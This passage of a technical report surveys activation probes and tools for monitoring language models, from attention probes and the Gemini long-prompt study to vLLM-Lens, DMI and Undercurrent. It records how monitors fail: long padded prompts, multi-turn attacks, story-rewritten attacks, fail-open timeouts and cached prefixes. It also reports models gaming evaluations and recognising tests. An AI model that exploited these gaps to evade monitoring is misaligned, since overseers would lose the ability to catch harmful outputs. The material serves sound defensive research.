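aₖⱼ = exp(qₖ·hⱼ + rₖj) / Σₘ exp(qₖ·hₘ + rₖm)

Each head k has two learned vectors, vₖ and qₖ. The vector vₖ scores each token j as a linear probe would, and qₖ determines the token's weight aₖⱼ. Each head's weights add up to one. The learned number rₖ lets a head favour early or late tokens. At a width of 4,096, a probe with eight heads has about 65,500 parameters, 16 times as many as a linear probe.

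If qₖ and rₖ are zero, every token gets the same weight and the head is a mean probe. A very large rₖ puts all the weight on the last token. An attention probe can reproduce either a mean probe or a last-token probe, so one might expect it to do at least as well as both.

EleutherAI got mixed results when it tested this on activations from two small Gemma models, using 11 public classification datasets and another group of datasets from earlier work on individual neurons. On the 11 datasets, mean probes generally beat last-token probes, and attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes. Attention probes with one head did better than mean probes on some datasets and worse on others. On the other group, last-token probes beat mean probes, and attention probes had no clear advantage over last-token probes. Attention probes can imitate last-token probes, but this flexibility only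 helps if training finds the right weights.

Part of the attention probes' apparent advantage came from the optimiser. When EleutherAI trained both kinds of probe with AdamW, attention probes with eight heads always beat mean probes. The mean probes improved when trained with LBFGS, and some caught up. EleutherAI concluded that attention probes are "mostly comparable" to whichever simpler probe suits the dataset. They are still useful when a researcher doesn't know which one that is. The attention weights also show which words a probe relies on, which is useful to know before trusting it. On a dataset of short biographies, one probe attended to words related to gender.

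### Long prompts in the Gemini study

The dilution in the worked example also affects attention probes. If a head gives one crucial token e⁵ (about 148) times as much weight as any other, that token gets 60% of the total weight in a text of 100 tokens, 13% in a text of 1,000, and 0.015% in a text of a million.

Kramár and colleagues measured this with their padded cyberattack prompts and with harmless prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. Their attention probes first pass each activation through a small neural network and leave out the position term. They compared these probes with several variants and with a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Flash:

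| Classifier | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 6.1% | 0.7% |

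The MultiMax probe replaces each head's weighted average with its highest-scoring token. It caught every attack but flagged most harmless prompts, as the maximum did in the worked example. The windowed probe was the best compromise. It was trained only on short prompts, which avoided the large amount of compute needed to train on long ones. At one point the paper attributes the attention probe's trouble with long prompts to overtriggering, but the results show that it triggered too rarely.

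The attention probe's overall error was 3.5% despite the missed attacks, because the metric weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That weighting is sensible when nearly all traffic is harmless, but it means the overall error can be low even when a probe fails almost completely on one kind of input. The windowed probe also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

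How a probe combines tokens affected test error more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points. Choosing the best start on validation data typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the linear mean probe to the best architecture lowered it by almost 4 points. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 designs. It produced probes similar to MultiMax on its own.

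The strongest results came from combining a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies those where the probe's score falls between two thresholds. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

An attention probe is a good choice if the texts it will be used on resemble its training data. Kramár and colleagues found that it did very well on public datasets where this was the case. If live prompts may be much longer than the training texts, researchers should test on long prompts and consider a windowed probe. Neither type of probe needs to reread the text as the model writes. For each head, an attention probe can keep one running total of the weights and another of the weighted scores, then divide the second by the first.

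### Four smaller libraries

probelab-py has no connection with Serrano's probelab, although its own description also uses the name "probelab", so a paper that uses either should give the full package name. Version 0.1.0 works with Hugging Face and TransformerLens models. It trains a probe on each layer and then tests whether the direction affects what the model does. For a direction w of length one, it replaces each activation h with h − (w·h)w at every layer while the model writes, which removes that direction. A language model then judges the answers, for example by counting refusals, and the library ranks the layers by how much the count changed. This is a valuable test for claims about how a model works. A monitor doesn't need to pass it, because a direction can predict harmful requests well without influencing the answer.

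*Probes* describes version 0.4.0 of Tim Zuiderveld's probekit, a library that fits many linear probes at once on a GPU, such as one for each layer. Its logistic regression solver uses Newton's method, which needs a table of second derivatives. At a width of 4,096, that table takes 67 MB per probe, or 2.1 GB for 32 layers, so the solver switches to a method that avoids storing it when memory is short. probekit also fits probes that use only a few inputs, which suits sparse autoencoders (networks that re-express an activation as a large set of features, few of them active at once). The description calls the library "lightweight" but includes a warning that it installs PyTorch, scikit-learn and SAELens.

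reprobe, which its author develops on GitHub as levashi/reprobe, covers capture, training, monitoring and steering, which means changing activations to alter the model's behaviour. It trains one set of probes for the prompt and another for the tokens that the model writes, since activations may differ between the two. It saves activations to disk as it goes, so a large dataset doesn't have to fit in memory. By default, the monitor averages the probabilities across layers for each token and reports the highest result. Users have to clear its memory between answers, or scores from one carry over into the next. The author describes version 0.1.0 as a first open-source library and asks for feedback. The introductory example is missing a comma and doesn't run as printed, so new users should expect some rough edges.

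tdhook has a module that attaches a probe to every part of a PyTorch model whose name matches a pattern. It includes linear and difference-of-means probes, and an unusual type that takes two activations, h₁ and h₂, and multiplies two linear scores: s = (u·h₁)(v·h₂) + b. Such a probe can test for a relationship between two places in a model, for example whether two features have the same sign, which no weighted sum of the two activations can do. The library raises an error at the end of a run if one activation of a pair never arrived. For ordinary safety probes, it offers little that the simpler libraries lack.

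### Why probe training has no common home

On 31 October 2024, the GitHub user tom-pollak opened a pull request titled *feat: Add linear probe trainer* on SAELens, the main library for training sparse autoencoders. The trainer would have trained probes on the activation datasets that SAELens could already produce. David Chanin, who helps maintain the library, considered it out of scope because nothing about a linear probe is specific to sparse autoencoders. Johnny Lin supported it and didn't want users to need a separate library for every method. Curt Tigges replied that probing shares almost no code with the rest of SAELens. He proposed starting a separate probing library and inviting tom-pollak to submit the code there.

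The discussion ends with that proposal. Tom-pollak marked the pull request as ready for review on 17 July 2025. It was still open in April 2026, with no further replies and no mention of a new library.

Tigges's argument largely explains why no shared library has emerged. Fitting a linear probe takes a few lines of scikit-learn, so a shared library would save little work. The difficult parts are choosing texts, tokens, pooling and baselines, and these vary between projects. There is a stronger reason to share libraries for capturing activations, because every new model architecture creates the same work for all their users. lmprobe, both probelabs, probekit and reprobe are recent, and most appear to be one person's work.

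This arrangement has drawbacks that aren't apparent from fitting a single probe in scikit-learn. Each library has its own names and defaults, so "mean pooling" or "layer 0" may mean different things in different libraries, and none has enough users for people to find bugs quickly. However, training code is easier to replace than capture code. A researcher who saves activations as plain arrays can refit the same probe in another library within minutes if the first one stops working.

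## vLLM-Lens: capturing activations from very large models

Some behaviour that safety researchers want to study may appear only in very large models. In early 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found signs that GLM-5 (about 750 billion parameters) games evaluations. It also found that Kimi K2.5 (a trillion parameters) can recognise that it is being tested. AISI didn't find the same behaviour in smaller models. Existing tools for capturing activations didn't support models of this size, couldn't spread one over several machines or were far too slow. AISI therefore built vLLM-Lens, an MIT-licensed plugin that captures activations inside the serving engine vLLM.

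### Why size calls for a serving engine

At one byte per parameter, GLM-5's weights take up about 745 GB, so they need at least ten GPUs with 80 GB each. Engines divide such a model, or its work, in four ways:

- Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices across several GPUs, which all work on the same tokens.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU or group of GPUs a different block of consecutive layers.
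- Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. It puts different experts on different GPUs.
- Data parallelism runs several copies of a model and divides the requests among them.

Hugging Face Transformers can also spread a model over several GPUs, but an inference engine keeps them busier. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, describe two of the techniques involved. With continuous batching, the engine assembles a new batch every time it runs the model, so a request doesn't have to wait for a whole earlier batch to finish. The engine also records GPU operations as CUDA graphs and replays them.

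The interpretability company Goodfire needed activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens, or about 33 TB after compression. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire gives as an example of an unoptimised speed, would have taken almost a year. At 20,000 tokens per second, it would take less than two days. Goodfire was training a sparse autoencoder. A probe needs far less data, but even 10,000 texts of 500 tokens would take 14 hours at the lower speed and about four minutes at the higher one.

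### Finding one request's activations in a mixed batch

A vLLM-Lens user requests activations by adding the `output_residual_stream` argument to an ordinary generation call. The plugin intercepts the call and attaches PyTorch hooks to the model if they aren't already there. Separating the activations by request is harder, because the hook receives a single table in which the tokens of many requests are stacked.

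Suppose that three requests share a step and that two of them have asked for activations:

| Request | Tokens in this step | Rows of the table | What the hook copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 prompt tokens | 0 to 4 | Nothing |
| B | 1 token of an answer | 5 | Row 5 |
| C | 3 prompt tokens | 6 to 8 | Rows 6 to 8 |

vLLM keeps a list of the boundaries between requests, here 0, 5, 6 and 9, and another list of the requests' names. vLLM-Lens reads both and copies only the matching rows. In the next step, each request contributes one token, so the boundaries become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and B's activation moves to row 1. Code that kept reading row 5 would fail in this small batch. In a larger one it would pick up another request's activation without any error.

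Tensor parallelism complicates capture only slightly. Each GPU computes part of a layer's output, and the GPUs then add up their parts so that all of them hold the same residual stream. vLLM-Lens therefore copies activations from only one GPU, since copying from four, for example, would quadruple the data without adding information. It applies steering vectors on every GPU so that their residual streams stay identical.

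The plugin moves the captured rows to main memory and compresses them losslessly. When the request finishes, it collects the rows from the vLLM processes, removes any surplus and attaches the rest to the response. There are surplus rows because vLLM's scheduler often runs slightly past the end of an answer. Since the activations arrive only at the end, a probe can't use them to stop an answer partway through. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a separate library for that.

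Users should check that the number of captured vectors matches the number of tokens. Engines often reuse stored results when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, and a hook can't capture activations for tokens that the engine doesn't process again.

### Probes in Inspect evaluations

Inspect is AISI's open-source framework for testing language models. Its users write a task, run a model on it and score the answers. Installing vLLM-Lens adds a new kind of model provider to Inspect, which users select with a prefix to the model's name:

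```python
from inspect_ai.model import GenerateConfig, get_model

model = get_model("vllm-lens/meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct")
config = GenerateConfig(
    max_tokens=200,
    extra_body={"extra_args": {"output_residual_stream": [16]}},
)
output = await model.generate(prompt, config=config)
h = output.metadata["activations"]["residual_stream"]
```

An Inspect scorer can then run a probe on `h` and record the result next to the score for the written answer. Before vLLM-Lens, researchers commonly generated answers with vLLM and then ran them through Transformers to get the activations. The second run takes extra time, and it can introduce errors because the two programs don't compute exactly the same numbers. vLLM-Lens lets researchers run probes during automated audits, where one model questions another over many turns. A single batch can mix requests that need probes, steering or neither.

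Cooney's *vLLM-lens* (2026), the package's project page, warns that the plugin sacrifices flexibility for this speed. It works only with the residual stream, so capturing anything else, such as the values inside attention heads, requires editing its source code. Most probes are unaffected by this limit. AISI's developers suggest that coding agents can add hooks fairly easily, but they also found that these agents struggle to reason about vLLM's internals.

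PyPI's *recent updates for vllm-lens* (2026) lists version 1.0.0 on 13 March 2026 and version 1.1.0 on 14 April, with no further release by May. Alan Cooney developed vLLM-Lens, building on an idea from Sid Black. The plugin reads vLLM's internal records of each batch, so a change to those records could break it.

### The speed test

AISI timed several tools on OPT-30B, a model that Meta released in 2022. Each generated 1,000 completions of prompts from Alpaca, a collection of short instructions, while capturing the residual stream at one layer for every token. The results, relative to vLLM-Lens, were:

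| Tool | Time taken |
|---|---|
| vLLM without capture | About 0.8 |
| vLLM-Lens | 1 |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 |
| NNsight 0.6.3 running on vLLM | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

vLLM-Lens was thus about 20% slower than vLLM alone. AISI used each tool's default settings and followed its documentation where possible. vLLM chooses its own batch sizes. For Transformers and TransformerLens, the developers started with batches of 512 and halved the size until the run fitted in the GPU's memory.

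The developers note that they ran the test on Isambard, the computing cluster on which they had tuned vLLM-Lens, which may have favoured it. However, they expect its advantage to be greater in realistic audits, where different requests need different operations. They didn't test NNsight's remote service. They also don't say which version of TransformerLens they used, which matters because version 3 changed how the library runs models.

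The result for NNsight is out of date. NNsight was slower than Transformers even though it ran on vLLM, and AISI attributes most of the slowdown to problems that NNsight's developers were already fixing. In a provisional test, the unreleased fix made NNsight as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU, but NNsight was still 1.9 times slower on four GPUs with tensor parallelism. NDIF had reached version 0.8.4 by late November, so timing the current releases would be a better basis for choosing between the two.

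The 20% slowdown may also not hold for a single conversation. Because vLLM-Lens relies on ordinary PyTorch hooks, it presumably can't use CUDA graph replay. This makes little difference with a large batch, which keeps the GPU busy, but with a small batch the GPU spends more of its time waiting for the CPU.

### Later measurements of NNsight and TransformerLens

Blum and colleagues compared NNsight and TransformerLens with plain vLLM on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering the model at one layer increased the average time between output tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. Probes also caused large slowdowns. OrigaMI, which Blum and colleagues built, compiles steering and probing operations into vLLM's CUDA graphs and added only 1.2%.

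*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used Transformers as the baseline instead, testing three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on one H100 GPU. NNsight's overhead averaged 39% when it captured one activation per layer. When it captured seven tensors per layer, its overhead averaged 62%, compared with 47% for plain PyTorch hooks.

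These tests support AISI's finding that the older tools are much slower than an engine, but the gap depends heavily on the setup. In Blum and colleagues' test, TransformerLens took 5.4 times as long per token as plain vLLM. AISI's figures imply that it took about 54 times as long to finish the whole job. Scheduling probably explains part of the difference, since vLLM gains most when it processes many requests together. The gap may be much smaller for a researcher who runs the model once over fixed texts without generating text.

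### Lie-detection probes on models up to Kimi K2.5

AISI also timed an evaluation of three lie-detection probes on five models. It used the 371 examples of a dataset called Roleplaying and machines with four H100 GPUs each:

| Model | Parameters | Machines | Pipeline stages | GPUs per stage | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1:56 |
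| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 745 billion | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4:26 |

The run on Kimi K2.5 took less than five minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 1.2 GPU-hours, which is short enough for a researcher with access to 16 such GPUs to repeat many times. Run time doesn't simply rise with parameter count, partly because all of these models except Gemma are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

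These figures measure only speed, not whether the probes detected lies in the larger models. There is also no comparison with another tool at this scale. AISI tried to run NNsight's vLLM version on several machines, but it ran out of memory with small models and just over 100 examples.

### vLLM Hook and DMI

Two other projects capture activations inside vLLM. IBM's vLLM Hook is for monitoring and modifying models that are already in service. DMI (Deep Model Inspector), from the University of Maryland, records large amounts of internal data while a model runs. They compare with vLLM-Lens as follows:

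| | vLLM-Lens | vLLM Hook v1 | DMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Research on very large models | Monitoring and steering deployed models | Continuous recording of internal data |
| What it captures | Residual stream | Hidden states, and attention queries and keys | Residual stream, attention and MLP tensors, logits |
| Method | PyTorch hooks copy the requested rows | CUDA graphs write to fixed buffers | CUDA graphs write to a buffer that a separate thread empties |
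| Published slowdown | About 20%, one layer | "Small", with no figure | About 6% on average in moderate online use |
| Largest model in published speed tests | 1 trillion parameters | None | 14 billion parameters |

The slowdowns come from different models and workloads, so they don't rank the tools.

IBM's first version, v0, was slow. Yu and colleagues tested it on vLLM 0.17.0, capturing hidden states (the residual stream between layers) from every layer. Even at one new request per second, the first token of an answer took 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds without capture. Later tokens took five to eight times as long as normal. Yu and colleagues attribute the delays to v0's hooks, which prevent CUDA graph replay and make the model wait while each one copies data to the CPU.

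*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign, dated 4 November, that addresses the second problem. It reserves a buffer for each layer in advance and includes writes to that buffer in the recorded GPU operations. Ordinary PyTorch hooks are still available, but only with replay turned off. Yu and colleagues' measurements therefore don't apply to v1. Ko and colleagues call v1's effect on generation speed small but don't report a measurement.

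vLLM Hook separates capture from analysis. A "worker" captures or changes activations according to a configuration file, and an "analyzer" turns the captured data into a score. One of its examples is a probe for AI agents. It reads the last prompt token's activation and estimates whether the agent's next action will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. vLLM Hook had three maintainers and eight named outside contributors in November, so it depends less on one person than most of the training libraries do. But v1 requires the newer of vLLM's two "model runners", the part of the engine that executes the model, which ties it to recent versions of vLLM.

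DMI also puts capture inside the CUDA graph. At each chosen point, a GPU operation copies the tensor into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that the program reuses in a loop. While the model runs, a separate CPU thread empties the buffer, matches each tensor to its request and can store it in a database. With several GPUs, each keeps its own buffer and labels its data so that users can reassemble it. DMI's overhead averaged 1.9% and 3.6% on the Transformers tests where NNsight's averaged 39% and 62%.

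This design helps most when a researcher wants a lot of data, and a project that probes a few layers is unlikely to need it. At a width of 4,096, one layer's residual stream takes up 8 KB per token. At 20,000 tokens per second, that is only 0.16 GB per second, while the link between a modern GPU and the CPU can carry tens of gigabytes per second. To overload the link, Yu and colleagues had to capture 325 tensors at once, including full attention patterns, and the overhead then reached 575% to 726%. DMI can skip some requests when this happens, which in one test cut the overhead from 692% to 56%.

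Capture can also slightly change what a model computes. GPU software often merges neighbouring operations, and reading a value between them prevents the merge. Yu and colleagues found that capturing the residual stream left the output of a small Qwen model bit-for-bit identical, while capturing attention queries or keys changed it slightly in 16-bit arithmetic.

In July, the project's code page, *DMI* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), described the software as a research preview that supported the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families and whose interface might change. A newer option is interp-engine, which the website Neuronpedia built for its own model-exploration tools and released as open source on 31 August (Lin, *Introducing*, 2026).

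### vLLM's built-in access to hidden states

vLLM's maintainers have accepted built-in access to hidden states, but for a purpose other than probing. Liu (2025) had proposed an optional feature for this. A maintainer closed the proposal on 6 March 2026 because vLLM had by then merged a more complete version, which is available from release 0.18.0.

Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the feature was meant to help train draft models. A draft model is a small model that predicts the next few tokens so that the large model can check them all at once, which speeds up generation. Many draft models take the large model's activations as input, so training them requires capturing a lot of activations. The feature also had to avoid slowing vLLM down for the many users who don't need it.

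The solution reuses existing parts of vLLM. The engine sends activations to a dummy draft model, which makes no guesses and only stores them in the memory that vLLM manages for attention. Another component then writes them to a file, and the response contains the file's location. Schmitt-Ulms considers it impractical to put the activations in the response, because four layers of an 8,000-token text take up 268 MB at a width of 4,096. vLLM-Lens does put them in the response, so its users should request few layers for long texts.

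The feature at first saved activations only for the prompt. By 24 November 2026, vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* listed an option to include the answer's tokens, which makes the feature usable for deception probes. Users choose the layers when they start the engine, whereas vLLM-Lens lets them choose layers for each request. They also have to turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts over several steps. The final layer's number equals the number of layers in the model, so the numbering appears to match Transformers' list of hidden states, where each layer's index is one higher than the hook's.

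Both rival projects report advantages over the built-in feature. IBM's *vLLM.hook* reports that, as of August, vLLM Hook has much lower latency when a probe needs only the last token, and that its latency doesn't grow with prompt length. IBM also objects that the built-in method must load a draft model. This model is only a dummy, but the activations take up memory that vLLM could otherwise use to serve more requests. DMI's developers measured 15 to 17 times less overhead than the built-in feature on Qwen3-4B when processing prompts in batches of 16 to 32. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* adds that DMI captured about 13 times as much data per token in this comparison.

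The developers ran these tests themselves, and the results matter most for heavy or continuous use. For building a probe's training set, the built-in feature has the advantage that vLLM's own developers maintain it. The documentation lists training draft models, distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) and offline analysis as recommended uses, but doesn't describe a way to run a probe while the model is answering.

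## Undercurrent: running a trained probe on live requests

Unlike vLLM-Lens, Undercurrent runs a trained probe while the model is still processing a request, and can end the request if the probe's score is too high. Khatri wrote it at Wrynx, the company that publishes the code under the Apache 2.0 licence. The library works with Transformers and vLLM but doesn't include trained probes. It only reads activations, so it can't steer a model.

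People using a live service are waiting for answers, so the operator has to decide how long a probe may delay a response and what happens if the probe fails. The code also has to match each activation to the right request. Undercurrent recomputes this mapping at every step, much as vLLM-Lens does.

Users' data must stay separate inside the probe as well. A probe that averages scores over an answer must store numbers between tokens, and in Python a list defined in the body of a class is shared by all objects of that class. If one user's harmful request produces token scores of 4 and 4 while another user's harmless request produces −3 and −3, a shared list gives both requests an average of 0.5. A threshold of 1 would then miss the harmful request, and a threshold of 0 would block the harmless one. Undercurrent creates a new probe object for each request and raises an error if a programmer defines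 a probe class with a shared list.

### The specification file

Users describe what to capture in a YAML file, a plain-text format for settings. This one sets up two probes:

```yaml
version: "1"
extraction_points:
  - name: cyber_gate
    execution_mode: inline
    probe_type: cyber_linear
    probe_kind: single_shot
    layers: 16
    position: "prompt[-1]"
    tensor_type: residual_stream
    intervention:
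      on_timeout: abort
      timeout_ms: 50
      mode: block_until_signal
  - name: deception_log
    execution_mode: async
    probe_type: deception_average
    probe_kind: trajectory
    layers: [12, 20]
    position: "generated[*]"
    until: generation_end
    tensor_type: residual_stream
    queue_depth: 32
```

The probe in the first entry reads the last prompt token's activation at layer 16, before the model writes anything, and can block the request. The probe in the second entry reads every token of the answer at two layers and only records its results. `probe_type` is the name under which the user registered the probe's code.

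Positions are relative to the boundary between prompt and answer, so the same file works for prompts of any length. Besides the two forms here, users can select a single token of the answer, a range, or every second or third token. `generated[-1]`, the last token of the answer, never matches during streaming because that token isn't known until the model finishes writing.

Besides the residual stream, an entry can capture the output of attention, the MLP (the part of a layer that works on each token separately) or the final normalisation. The command `undercurrent validate` checks a file for mistakes, and `undercurrent inspect-model` lists the layers available in a model. Keeping these settings in their own file lets a colleague review what a service reads from its users' requests without going through the probe code.

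### Inline probes and what happens when they fail

An inline probe runs as part of generation, and the model waits for it. The added delay per token is roughly

delay ≈ Σ m(t_c + t_p)

where the sum runs over the inline entries in the file. For each entry, m is the number of activations it captures for that token, t_c is the time to copy one activation to main memory, and t_p is the time the probe takes. Eight layers at 0.16 milliseconds each add 1.28 milliseconds.

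By default, the request waits for as long as the probe takes. Setting `mode` to `block_until_signal` limits the wait, and `on_timeout` determines what happens if the time runs out or the probe crashes: `continue` lets the answer go ahead unchecked (failing open), while `abort` ends the request (failing closed). Khatri recommends failing closed for safety gates where unchecked output would be worse than a truncated answer.

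Whether to fail open or closed depends on why the probe times out. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful and that the probe times out at random on one request in 1,000. Failing closed would then refuse 1,000 requests per million, of which only 0.1 on average would be harmful. Failing open would let them all through. But if attackers can find a way to make the probe time out, the unchecked requests will be mostly theirs, and failing open would let through the requests the gate is meant to block.

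Undercurrent also has a circuit breaker, which counts a probe's consecutive failures across all requests. After five, it logs a warning and switches the probe back to the default mode, to keep a failing probe from delaying every token by the full timeout. But the default mode has no time limit, so going by the paper's description, the switch could make the delays worse. If a probe takes 200 milliseconds and the timeout is 50, the wait per activation would rise from 50 to 200 milliseconds after the fifth failure. A probe that never finished could hold up a request indefinitely, and `on_timeout: abort` would no longer apply. Operators who rely on failing closed should test this with a deliberately slow probe before going live.

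How quickly an abort takes effect depends on the engine. With Transformers, generation stops before the next token. vLLM plans a whole step before it checks for aborted requests, so the model writes at least one more token, and a few more under heavy load. If vLLM's core runs in a separate process, up to one more step can pass before the probe receives the activation. Waiting for a slow probe also delays more requests in vLLM because it holds up the whole batch, including requests without a probe. Khatri advises against using `block_until_signal` in vLLM when many requests run at once.

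### Asynchronous probes and full queues

An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation. Undercurrent puts the activations in a queue, which holds 32 by default, and a separate thread passes them to the probe in order. The model doesn't wait for the probe, but the probe can't stop the answer. When the answer ends, the thread works through the rest of the queue, for up to 30 seconds by default, before the probe gives its final result.

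If the probe is slower than the model, the queue fills up. The user chooses between discarding the oldest activation in the queue (the default), discarding the new one, and making the model wait. Khatri tested all three with a probe that slept for 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to write a token, and a queue of four. The model was GPT-2 on a laptop, writing 64 tokens for each of 16 prompts:

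| Rule | Median time to last token | Activations processed | Activations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 2.96 s | – | – |
| `drop_oldest` | 2.67 s | 479 | 529 |
| `drop_newest` | 2.69 s | 503 | 505 |
| `block` | 5.96 s | 1,008 | 0 |

The two dropping rules didn't slow the model down, but `block` halved its speed. The number of dropped activations is about what one would expect, since in 2.7 seconds the probe has time for 27 of the 63 activations per answer, and four more are left in the queue at the end.

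Losing half the activations matters more for some probes than for others. An average over the answer may barely change, but a probe that takes the maximum score would lose a single decisive token about half the time, and a moving average over ten tokens would combine tokens that weren't next to each other. `drop_oldest` at least guarantees that the probe receives the end of the answer. Undercurrent counts the losses, so an operator can notice them and speed up the probe or read fewer tokens. `block` is suitable for collecting training data, when nobody is waiting.

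Undercurrent sends results to a log file or a web address. The logs record an activation's shape and number format instead of its contents, and the web output removes prompt text by default. This is sensible because both activations and scores derive from what users typed. The documentation recommends that operators tell users what they monitor and delete results they no longer need.

### The fused-residual error

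In Transformers, a Llama layer adds its MLP's output to the residual stream and returns the sum. vLLM postpones that addition. Its Llama-type layers return two tensors, the MLP output m and the residual stream r as it was before the MLP. The next layer then adds and normalises them in a single GPU operation, which is faster. The residual stream that a probe expects is

h = r + m

Hook code commonly takes the first item when a layer returns a tuple. That works for Transformers, but in vLLM it captures m alone. Take a model with a width of three, where r = (6, −2, 1) and m = (−1, 0.5, 1), and a probe with weights (1, 1, −1) and a bias of zero:

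| What the hook keeps | Activation | Probe's score | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item, m | (−1, 0.5, 1) | −1.5 | 1.15 |
| Second item, r | (6, −2, 1) | 3 | 0.27 |
| Sum, r + m | (5, −1.5, 2) | 1.5 | 0 |

The relative error is the length of the difference from the correct activation, divided by the length of the correct activation. Here the naive hook turns a positive score into a negative one. It raises no exception, and a shape check would not catch the bug because all three vectors have the same shape. The bug causes harm when the probe is trained on one tensor and run on a different one. A probe trained on m through the same faulty hook could work well, though its developer would be wrong about which activation it uses.

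Undercurrent computes the sum itself. It must do this immediately and in new memory, because vLLM's next operation overwrites both tensors. Layers that return one tensor, such as GPT-2's, need no correction. If a layer returns anything else, the library raises an error.

*ProbeX*, a public project that tests live probes on GPUs, independently supports this correction. According to its documentation, vLLM and SGLang, another serving engine, both return the pair, and their sum matches the residual stream in Transformers. The cosine similarity between the live and offline activations was 0.9999.

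### Comparing captures across backends

Before each release, Undercurrent's developer runs a GPU test for this kind of mistake. The test builds a tiny Llama and a tiny GPT-2 with random weights and runs each on the same prompt in both Transformers and vLLM. The residual stream at the first and last layers must match to within a relative error of 0.001 for every token. Capturing m by mistake would give an error of around one, as in the example, so the test would detect it easily. Version 0.1.0 passed on an NVIDIA L4 with vLLM 0.28.0.

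The test uses 32-bit numbers, but live services usually run at 16 bits or fewer. Rounding to the common bfloat16 format can change a number by up to 0.4%, so even a correct capture might not meet the 0.001 limit. The test models are also tiny, so anyone deploying a probe should repeat the test on the actual model with a looser limit, comparing the probe's scores as well as the activations.

Such a comparison matters most if the live model uses quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. In the *ProbeX* tests, 8-bit weights and two established 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, did not damage the probes, but plain rounding to 4 bits lowered the AUROC of one privacy probe by 0.23. The developer also tested a check that computes a new difference-of-means direction on the quantized model and compares it with the probe's original direction. It identified every damaged probe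 without false alarms, but the developer validated it on the same results that led to it.

### Delay on a laptop and on a GPU

Khatri measured Undercurrent's overhead only on a laptop CPU, using Transformers and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. In each setup, the model generated 64 tokens for each of 16 prompts, three times. Without Undercurrent, it produced 21.3 tokens per second, with a standard deviation of 1.1 between repeats. With up to eight probes attached, speeds ranged from 20.5 to 22.7 tokens per second. Several setups with probes were slightly faster than the one without, which can only be noise, so Khatri doesn't give an overall overhead figure.

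Timing the probes directly was more informative. Computing an activation's length took about 24 microseconds, and running a small neural network with random weights took about 160. Eight of these networks added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the 47 milliseconds the laptop needed for each token.

Khatri reports no overhead measurements on a GPU. The percentage overhead would probably be higher there, because the model runs much faster while the probes still run on the CPU, after the activations are copied from the GPU. If a GPU took 10 milliseconds per token, the same 1.28 milliseconds would add 13%.

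Running without CUDA graph replay may slow generation more than the probes do. vLLM has to run this way because Undercurrent relies on Python hooks. In the *ProbeX* tests on A100 and H100 GPUs, turning replay off increased the time per output token by 194% in vLLM and 76% in SGLang with one request at a time. At 194%, a 10-millisecond token would take 29 milliseconds, an increase about 15 times as large as the time added by the eight probes.

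*ProbeX* avoids this loss with a capture operation that becomes part of the recorded graph, like those in DMI and vLLM Hook v1. The operation added almost nothing to the time per token. Undercurrent's plans include probes that run on the GPU, which would remove the copying but wouldn't by themselves restore graph replay.

A live probe can miss a lot when an engine reuses stored results for prompts that begin alike. In the *ProbeX* tests, probes that read tokens inside the prompt missed 94.4% of them on requests with a long shared beginning. Making the engine process every token again cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2. A probe on the last prompt token avoids this problem because the engine always processes that token, so `prompt[-1]` is the safest position for a gate.

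### The toxicity example

Undercurrent's code includes an example that trains a probe and then deploys it. Khatri ran it on 2,000 texts from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that volunteers and paid raters have scored for toxicity. Half were toxic. The script captured GPT-2's residual stream at the last token of each comment and fitted logistic regression at five layers, using 1,400 comments for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing:

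| Layer | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AUROC | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.847 | 0.854 |

Each layer took about four minutes on the laptop, almost all of it spent capturing activations. The results for layers 3 to 11 are too close to identify a best layer, since 300 test comments leave an uncertainty of about 0.02.

The script saved the layer 6 probe with a record of which activations it reads, then loaded the probe into Undercurrent as an inline probe. A friendly comment about a recipe scored 0.025, and the model answered normally. An insult scored 0.991, and generation stopped after one token, a line break.

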